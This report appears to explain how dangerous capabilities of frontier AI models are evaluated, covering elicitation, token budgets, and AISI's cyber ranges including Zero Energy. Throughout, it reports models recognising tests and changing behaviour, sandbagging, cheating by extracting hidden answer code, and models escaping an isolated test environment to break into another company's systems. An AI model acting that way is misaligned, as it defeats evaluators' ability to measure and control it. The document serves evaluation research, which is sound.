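Refusals are the most common source of confusion between capability and alignment evaluations. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, capability testers would discard a refusal, since the model wasn't trying. The Code of Practice similarly requires companies to give their testers the resources to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, and calls for access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But Shevlane and colleagues list resistance to malicious users among the behaviours that alignment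 evaluations should look for, so the same refusal would be a good result in those evaluations.

A model's knowledge that it is being tested is a capability, and both lists include it. Behaving differently as a result is a propensity, since a model might recognise a test and still do its best. This capability makes every other result less certain, because a low hacking score may mean that the model recognised the test and held back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, found that models were telling tests from real use more often, which could allow dangerous abilities to go undetected.

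Finding software flaws is also hard to classify because the same skill helps attackers exploit flaws and defenders fix them, and a test of it gives the same score in either case. Anderljung and colleagues thought that automated flaw-finding could eventually help defenders more, provided they find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the balance between attackers and defenders as uncertain. Even so, the skill counts as a dangerous capability under the 2023 definition because it could contribute to severe harm.

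The risk the skill creates also depends on who can use the model and how well potential victims protect themselves. The Code of Practice lists such factors separately from capabilities and propensities. They include how a company releases the model, how many people use it, how easily someone could steal it, and the balance between attack and defence. A company can reduce the risk by limiting access without making the model less capable.

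### Assuming the worst

Shevlane and colleagues propose a simple rule for using the results: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. A misaligned model is one that doesn't behave as its developers intended. They give the rule in one sentence, but the reasoning behind it has several steps:

1. The model's abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if a person, or the model itself, used them for that purpose.
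2. Its developers can't yet show that this won't happen.
3. Wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe could be far worse than taking unnecessary precautions with a harmless one.
4. Developers should therefore treat the model as highly dangerous until they have good evidence that it is under control.

The comparison of costs in the third step is implicit in the paper, but the rule depends on it. Capability tests are relevant only to the first step.

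Evaluators assume the worst about intent because developers can't know what every user will want, and a model's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about its future actions. Barnes imagined a model that could destroy a civilisation but always said, when asked, that it loved humanity. Testers can try far fewer prompts than users will, so the model might still do something terrible in an unusual case. It might also be deceptively aligned. Shevlane and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot's claim not to mind being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

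The rule allows a release if developers have very strong controls against misuse and strong assurance from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended. Some companies have been even more cautious, adding safeguards before anyone had established that their models had a dangerous capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

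*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. This is a problem for the inability argument that ARC Evals hoped to make.

A company that assumes the worst may restrict a model that nobody would have misused, and people who would have used it to fix software or study diseases lose out. The rule also becomes less useful as models improve. Once every leading model is capable enough to count as dangerous, the rule no longer helps anyone choose between them, and safety depends on controls and alignment evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest part to build.

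### Whether danger belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

A phishing email, for example, may ask someone to open a link because a project deadline is close. The text is ordinary, and the harm comes from the website behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too. Similarly, would-be bioterrorists can already find information about pathogens online. Obtaining materials, keeping cultures alive and spreading the result would be harder for them, and most of their questions about those steps would be ordinary biology questions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse mostly have to be outside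 the model, as email scanners are.

This is a strong argument against relying on refusals but a much weaker one against capability tests, which Narayanan and Kapoor didn't want to abandon. They thought it pointless to ask whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They wanted testers to give early warning of what attackers could do with the best models, such as automating a whole cyberattack from researching the victim to hiding the traces. They also wanted outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds a powerful attack tool may find a danger it can't prevent and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

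*AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is mainly about misuse, and says that its argument applies less strongly to other failures. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No outside attacker had directed them. Better isolation might have stopped the models, but their abilities and behaviour also mattered. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it or in the way people use it.

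A definition from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, takes account of a model's surroundings as well as its skills. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The capability becomes significantly dangerous if many more people can then cause the harm, or can cause it much faster, more reliably, more secretly or on a larger scale.

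Musheno compares bringing about a harmful outcome to climbing a ladder, with rungs that include money, expertise, equipment and staff. An attacker may already have some of these, and a model can add others. An explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't bring an ordinary person any closer to a bomb, because that person has no centrifuges or nuclear material. But a state with its own nuclear industry may lack only some specialised knowledge, which a model could supply.

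On this view, an evaluation should establish:

- which harm it concerns, and the point at which that harm becomes feasible
- who the attacker is, and what they already have
- which obstacle the model removes or weakens
- how much that changes the speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or expertise involved
- which human and physical obstacles remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders

Musheno's test addresses much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, and it can lead to a different conclusion from the 2023 rule. Suppose a model could carry out a devastating cyberattack, but attackers already had free software that worked just as well. Shevlane and colleagues would treat the model as highly dangerous because its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm. Under Musheno's test, it would count as adding little. The test is therefore better for deciding which new models need attention,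 but it requires far more information. Testers have to know what different attackers can already do, and uplift experiments, which compare people with and without a model's help, can supply only part of that.

### Limits acknowledged in 2023

Shevlane and colleagues anticipated some of these difficulties in their list of limitations. They noted that risk depends on factors beyond the AI system. A model might later use newer models as tools, or society might prove less resilient than expected. Testers also can't foresee every route to extreme harm, and a highly capable model might find one nobody had considered. Asking about credible paths, as Musheno does, doesn't solve this problem.

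Developers can test small models to estimate what a larger one will do, but some abilities appear only at larger scale. In 2023, too few outside organisations could audit models. Even good tests could do harm if people trusted them too much and released a risky model because it had passed.

Some properties are hard to find. Deceptive alignment is one of them, and it is partly why Shevlane and colleagues didn't want to rely only on observed behaviour. Researchers sometimes miss a capability because they haven't asked in the right way. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step could significantly improve its performance.

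## Getting a model to show its best performance

A score on a dangerous-capability evaluation depends partly on the testers, because changing the prompt alone can improve a model's performance, as it did for GPT-3. Drawing out a model's best performance on a task is called elicitation, and two teams that put different amounts of effort into it can report different results for the same model.

In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks and measured its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. With METR's own scaffold, the horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. With the scaffold from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it was less than an hour. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks weren't identical, but a tester who had used only the Codex scaffold would have judged the model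 much less capable.

Guidelines from METR (2024) advise testers to seek the model's best performance, partly because someone who stole the model could fine-tune it to perform better. Outsiders might also suspect a developer of adjusting the model to fail the specific tasks in the test. Such an adjustment would be harder to hide if testers were actively trying to raise the score.

### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

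Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, grouped the ways of improving a finished model into five kinds:

- teaching it to use tools, such as a web browser
- changing the prompt, for example by adding a few solved problems
- building a scaffold around it
- generating many answers and choosing between them
- producing better data for fine-tuning

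Different techniques can be compared by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing power a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C does as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain was more than 20.

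Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single one. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. But such cheap improvements mean that a model may become more dangerous after its developer has tested it. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protections at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous.

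METR (2024) measured how much fine-tuning and better scaffolding improved agents built on GPT-4, using 195 moderately easy tasks. In a simple scaffold, the base model, trained only to predict text, completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned, completed 30%. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. Most of the gain came from the developer's fine-tuning, which suggested that outsiders working with a well-trained model weren't missing much of its capability. However, METR had only limited access to the models and allowed at most 500,000 tokens per task.

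Fine-tuning for a particular skill can still make a large difference to a small model. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on artificial examples of agents working through hacking challenges. Its success rate on a capture-the-flag benchmark rose from 2.0% to 7.7% with one attempt per challenge. That is still low, but it is nearly four times what a test of the original model would have shown.

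Small changes in wording can also affect results, so Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of industry practice, recommends checking results by asking for the same information in several ways. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that elicitation methods often don't transfer well between models and tasks. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and has introduced standard procedures so that its teams can compare their experiments.

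### Correcting a failure

An agent may fail at an early step for a trivial reason, and testers then learn nothing about the later steps. METR's guidelines advise them to look at why each run failed before deciding whether to count it.

METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's ability. For example, the scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the agent may have refused the task or submitted its work unchecked with plenty of tokens left. Testers can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. A failure is probably real if the agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of earlier information. Testers should try to overcome such weaknesses on a separate set of practice tasks, but should not correct any that remain in the final test.

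Some failures fall between these. They have an easy fix for one task, but the same fix might do harm on others. For example, an agent that carefully checks each step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. METR lets testers correct these failures too, or work on them during practice and count any that remain as real failures. METR based this scheme on experience and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall neatly into these categories.

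The phishing test in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* shows why it is useful to correct a model during a run. The agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions, and researchers overrode each refusal. It went on to research the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. If the run had ended at a refusal, the researchers would not have found this more serious weakness.

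Faulty tasks can also lower a model's score. When METR looked through failed runs on its software tasks, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed something the agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure was heavily biased because it had examined only failures. Any unfairly easy tasks would have stayed in the set.

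### Larger budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task, to save money and keep comparisons fair. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise in which one model had reached its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while another had done so on only 19%. For most of the first model's failures, it is therefore unclear whether the model would have succeeded with more tokens.

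In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits for six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. When a run became too long for the model to take in at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. The table gives the average gain over the usual limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Gain in points |
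|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual limits for the two software benchmarks were already high, which helps explain the small gains there. On HealthBench, over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The mathematics result is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

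AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In its hacking tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, using a stricter definition that requires 80% success. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, so a fixed limit stops it on the longest tasks first. These are often the tasks that matter most to a dangerous-capability evaluation.

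Tight token limits can also hide how quickly models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that the trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

At 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. These costs add up because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI and its partner Irregular, a security company, suggest choosing a token limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the limit is too low for the model to finish, falls as the limit rises, and eventually rises again when extra tokens only prolong hopeless runs. The lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to what an attack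 would cost, but the limit that produces it is a worse guide to the most a model can do, since a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay far more for one success.

Giving a model more tokens doesn't always improve its performance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that more tokens improved results on Cybench, but not reliably on a benchmark in which agents investigate security incidents. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on the second benchmark with about a tenth of the tokens used by DeepSeek's models. Agents often used the extra tokens after they had missed the crucial piece of evidence. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt on its software tasks and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

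### Repeated attempts

Trying again is the simplest form of elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

A tester who runs the task once will probably see a failure. An attacker who can try ten times will almost certainly succeed.

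This calculation is most relevant when someone can tell whether an attempt has succeeded and keep trying until one does. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to each question on Humanity's Last Exam and counted the best one. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised the score by 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right. A hacker knows immediately whether an attack has worked, but a novice with ten different sets of laboratory instructions may be unable to tell which is correct, so the highest of ten scores would exaggerate how much the model helps the novice.

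Now suppose the model fails all ten attempts. Its true success rate p could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, testers look for the value at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

A model with a 26% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so ten failures are poor evidence that an attacker would fail too. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success.

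Even 300 failures are evidence only about the model tested, with the prompts, tools and limits used. If it failed every time because it lacked a tool, more attempts would add nothing, and it might succeed once someone supplied the tool. A failure therefore only suggests that the model lacks the ability, whereas a success proves that it has it, at least under the test conditions. This is the main weakness of the inability argument, which infers what a model can't do from a collection of failures.

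The success has to be genuine, however. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these numbers reliable. Extracting hidden code shows some skill at getting around restrictions, but not that the model can do the software task.

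### Models that recognise tests

Better tools and larger budgets help only if the model is trying to do the task. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Much of the evidence on how this awareness changes behaviour comes from tests of propensity.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models treated warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones. The models respected warnings less often in the test than in the real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although people usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is watching.

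Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to the models guessing what the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61% of the time, compared with only 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result shows that recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better.

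A small experiment in November found the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice describes it as very tentative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

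METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since evaluation awareness might have weakened them. METR recommended investigating that awareness more deeply.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might hold back in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats this as a possibility that testers have to consider. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a person might instruct a model to underperform, or the model might do so to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

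*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could tell when a model was deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models, two of which did so on some tasks. Another team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' outputs, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, because it missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three ordinary ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

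The hidden performance was much easier to restore than to detect. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task returned both underperforming models to full performance. It sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less for a capability test, because testers want the best score regardless of why the earlier score was lower. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now.

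The researchers had trained their models to underperform, and the tasks had clear right answers. A model that underperformed deliberately without being trained to might be harder to correct. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that fine-tuning can also fail when a model isn't underperforming deliberately. The model might do a task better in some inhuman way than by copying human demonstrations, or it might need more demonstrations than testers can provide.

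In 2025, METR assessed GPT-5 before its release and concluded that further small improvements to such models were unlikely to lead to uncontrolled replication or the automation of AI research. That conclusion would be unreliable if GPT-5 had been hiding its abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two checks. An AI monitor read the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote while working. This helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it also uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about the model, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

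METR's follow-up on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes this method in more detail. OpenAI stated that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities, hadn't directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR accepted these statements without checking them independently. It then examined 81 records of the model's work, some by hand and the rest with the help of a monitor. The monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, and METR's staff judged all of them false alarms. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could have missed some real ones.

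METR called its evidence weak. It relied more on the result fitting the trend from earlier models and agreeing with other benchmarks. It also thought the model too unreliable on long tasks to carry out sophisticated sabotage. That last reason becomes less convincing as models improve. Seven months later, METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about four times as long, and METR saw the model reasoning a good deal about the test environment.

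## Tests of hacking ability

Hacking is easier to score than most dangerous capabilities because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Building a realistic target is harder than scoring the attack. Someone who wants to steal a company's research has to survey its network, get into a first machine, gain more control over it, move on to other machines, and reach the research before anyone stops them. Testers can ask a model to carry out one of these stages or nearly all of them. They can use a target with known weaknesses or one that its builders tried to make secure.

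*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AISI, describes how the institute's tests have progressed since 2023, from questions in a chat window to small hacking puzzles and then to simulated attacks on whole networks.

### Capture-the-flag exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a self-contained target with at least one weakness, and tools for examining it. It succeeds if it finds and submits the text hidden in the target, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work. An exercise might involve breaking into a website, or working out how a program works without seeing its source code.

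In AISI's first published results, the best models made little progress even on challenges for university students. AISI now sorts its exercises into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, and it succeeded at expert level 73% of the time with up to 50 million tokens per run.

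That score shows that the model has many of an expert's separate skills, but not that it can combine them. A real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts days or weeks. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) also criticised these exercises for being unrealistic and for poorly representing the monitoring that defenders use to spot intruders. The model can also assume there is a weakness to find, while a real attacker could spend a month on a company's website without knowing whether it has one.

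### Cyber time horizons

AISI's exercises range from very short ones to one that would take an expert 12 hours, so it can estimate a time horizon for hacking much as METR does for software. AISI uses a success rate of 80%. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest.

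In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. (A reasoning model is one whose developer has trained it to work through a problem at length before answering.) If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

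h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d).

A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of about 5.9. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes nearly five doublings, which is more than three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster one.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either rate. AISI couldn't yet tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

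The estimate of 4.7 months changes little when any one of the earlier models is left out, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months. AISI also calculated that METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. This gives the estimate some support, although hacking and programming overlap too much for the two trends to be independent evidence.

AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens, although it knows that the cap makes models look worse. The cap lets it test old and new models under the same conditions. Without one, nobody can calculate a horizon for the newest models, because their success rate stays above 80% even on the longest tasks.

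The cap is already becoming less useful. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with the cap in place. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A time horizon estimated from six tasks, few of which a human has been timed on, is rough at best. The capped figures probably also understate how fast models are improving, since AISI found a steeper trend at a higher limit.

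### Networks with a planted route

AISI builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine its skills. A range is a simulated network of computers and services with weaknesses that experts have arranged in a chain, so that exploiting one lets the model reach the next. The model starts with access to the network and completes the range if it reaches the end of the chain. Testers also count the steps it completes, so they can compare models even when none finishes.

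AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

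A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in its first round of tests. AISI pointed out that this revealed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck earlier in the chain, in ordinary office systems.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. This checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

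The gap between 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts at "The Last Ones" could be due to chance, since two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The completion of "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release, so a test result may already be out of date for a model whose name hasn't changed. ARC's tests of GPT-4 had the same weakness.

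These ranges leave out the people and software that defend a network. A model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a clumsy attack scores as well as a stealthy one. The built-in chain of attack steps also guarantees that the network can be taken over. AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI said it couldn't be sure about well-defended networks and would have to build harder ranges to find out.

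### Zero Energy

AISI published results from one of those harder ranges, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with SpecterOps, an American security company. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

Nobody deliberately built a route to the goal into the test. According to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*, the experts hadn't found a complete route themselves. A success would therefore be strong evidence of hacking ability, though a model that failed might have been attempting an impossible task.

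The network has three separate parts, for office work, system management and research. Controlling the office computers doesn't give an attacker the same control over the research computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists defences including a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that detects and blocks malicious activity).

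The model starts on a computer connected to this network, without a username or password for any of the company's systems. It has analysis tools and can write its own, but it has no internet access or human help. AISI tells it the goal but gives no hints. To succeed, it must submit a scrambled form of the password for the chief administrator account in the research part of the network. An attacker could use this scrambled password to take control of the Windows computers there.

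AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, had come out only in July.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. A run of successes sets a lower limit on a model's true success rate. At 95% confidence, this limit is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%, for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 76% for GPT-6 Astra.

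Success rates therefore can't distinguish between the two models, and only time and cost show that the newer one is better at this. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median time by almost two thirds.

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs varied widely. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. TecnoAndroid reports that the longest took nearly 59 hours. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. The cost figures use OpenAI's public prices from November. They exclude the computers that host the network and the system that monitored the models, but an attacker wouldn't have to pay for either.

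The models also succeeded in a way that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges, where a model mostly had to recognise weaknesses that someone had put there. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. When an attempt failed, they investigated why and changed their approach.

Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that it had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts throughout 2026, but progress was still faster. A range is saturated when models pass it nearly every time, so that the score can no longer show how capable they are.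 A range that takes five months to build is a poor way to track models if it is saturated on its first day.

Other tests still include challenges that models have not solved. The security company Irregular runs one called FrontierCyber, in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17%, and also solved no elite challenges. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Even so, a model that succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy failed most of the hard challenges.

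### Caveats to the result

The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured network router let the models reach internal systems directly, when they should have had to break into an exposed machine first, though they still had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI calling this a position of "assumed compromise", a term for tests that begin after an attacker has already got in.

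Because of the error, the result is weak evidence about whether the models can break into a company from outside. The error has much less effect on the finding that the models could start from a foothold inside the network and take control of its best-protected part. AISI plans to correct the error and test models from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

No security team was defending the network either. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or cut off machines that the models had taken over. A 15-hour run would give a real team plenty of time to notice signs of an attack. The test didn't require the models to avoid detection, so it is unknown whether they could have been harder to detect.

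AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. That is the right choice for a capability evaluation, but the public can't use these versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that with safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, but an attacker would need the model to keep cooperating for hours. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

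Other differences from a real company are harder to weigh. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. Help Net Security notes that a Windows feature for protecting login details was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. These gaps helped the models, but the network also had no real users to trick and no neglected old systems, both of which often help attackers.

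Each run ended when the model obtained the administrator's credential, so the test didn't show whether the model could then steal the research or damage the systems.

AISI nevertheless described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI did not try better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human expert guiding the model, all of which could improve the results. That description is fair for the models' skill inside such a network, but it fits the danger to a real company less well, because the setup error and the missing defenders made the task easier than it should have been.

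### What it means for real organisations

AISI claims in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, using routes that nobody had deliberately put there. It doesn't claim that they could do the same to a company with a working security team. A real attacker would have to get round the developer's safeguards, gain initial access to the network, and avoid or outrun anyone watching.

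Another test suggests that good defences can stop a model that has taken over one machine from reaching others. *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation in which a model took over a deliberately exposed machine and extracted login details from it, then tried repeatedly to reach other machines and failed. The network used microsegmentation, which divides a network into very small zones and restricts the traffic between them. This account comes from Zero Networks, whose product did the blocking, and one failure by one model doesn't establish that a better model would also fail.

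The NCSC published its own assessment on the same day as AISI's results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh's warning that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. The results are also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

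Haigh was more worried about ordinary organisations. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. This inference seems reasonable. Although the test did not measure how models fare against a competent defender, many organisations have no one watching their network at night, and some have systems that nobody has updated for years.

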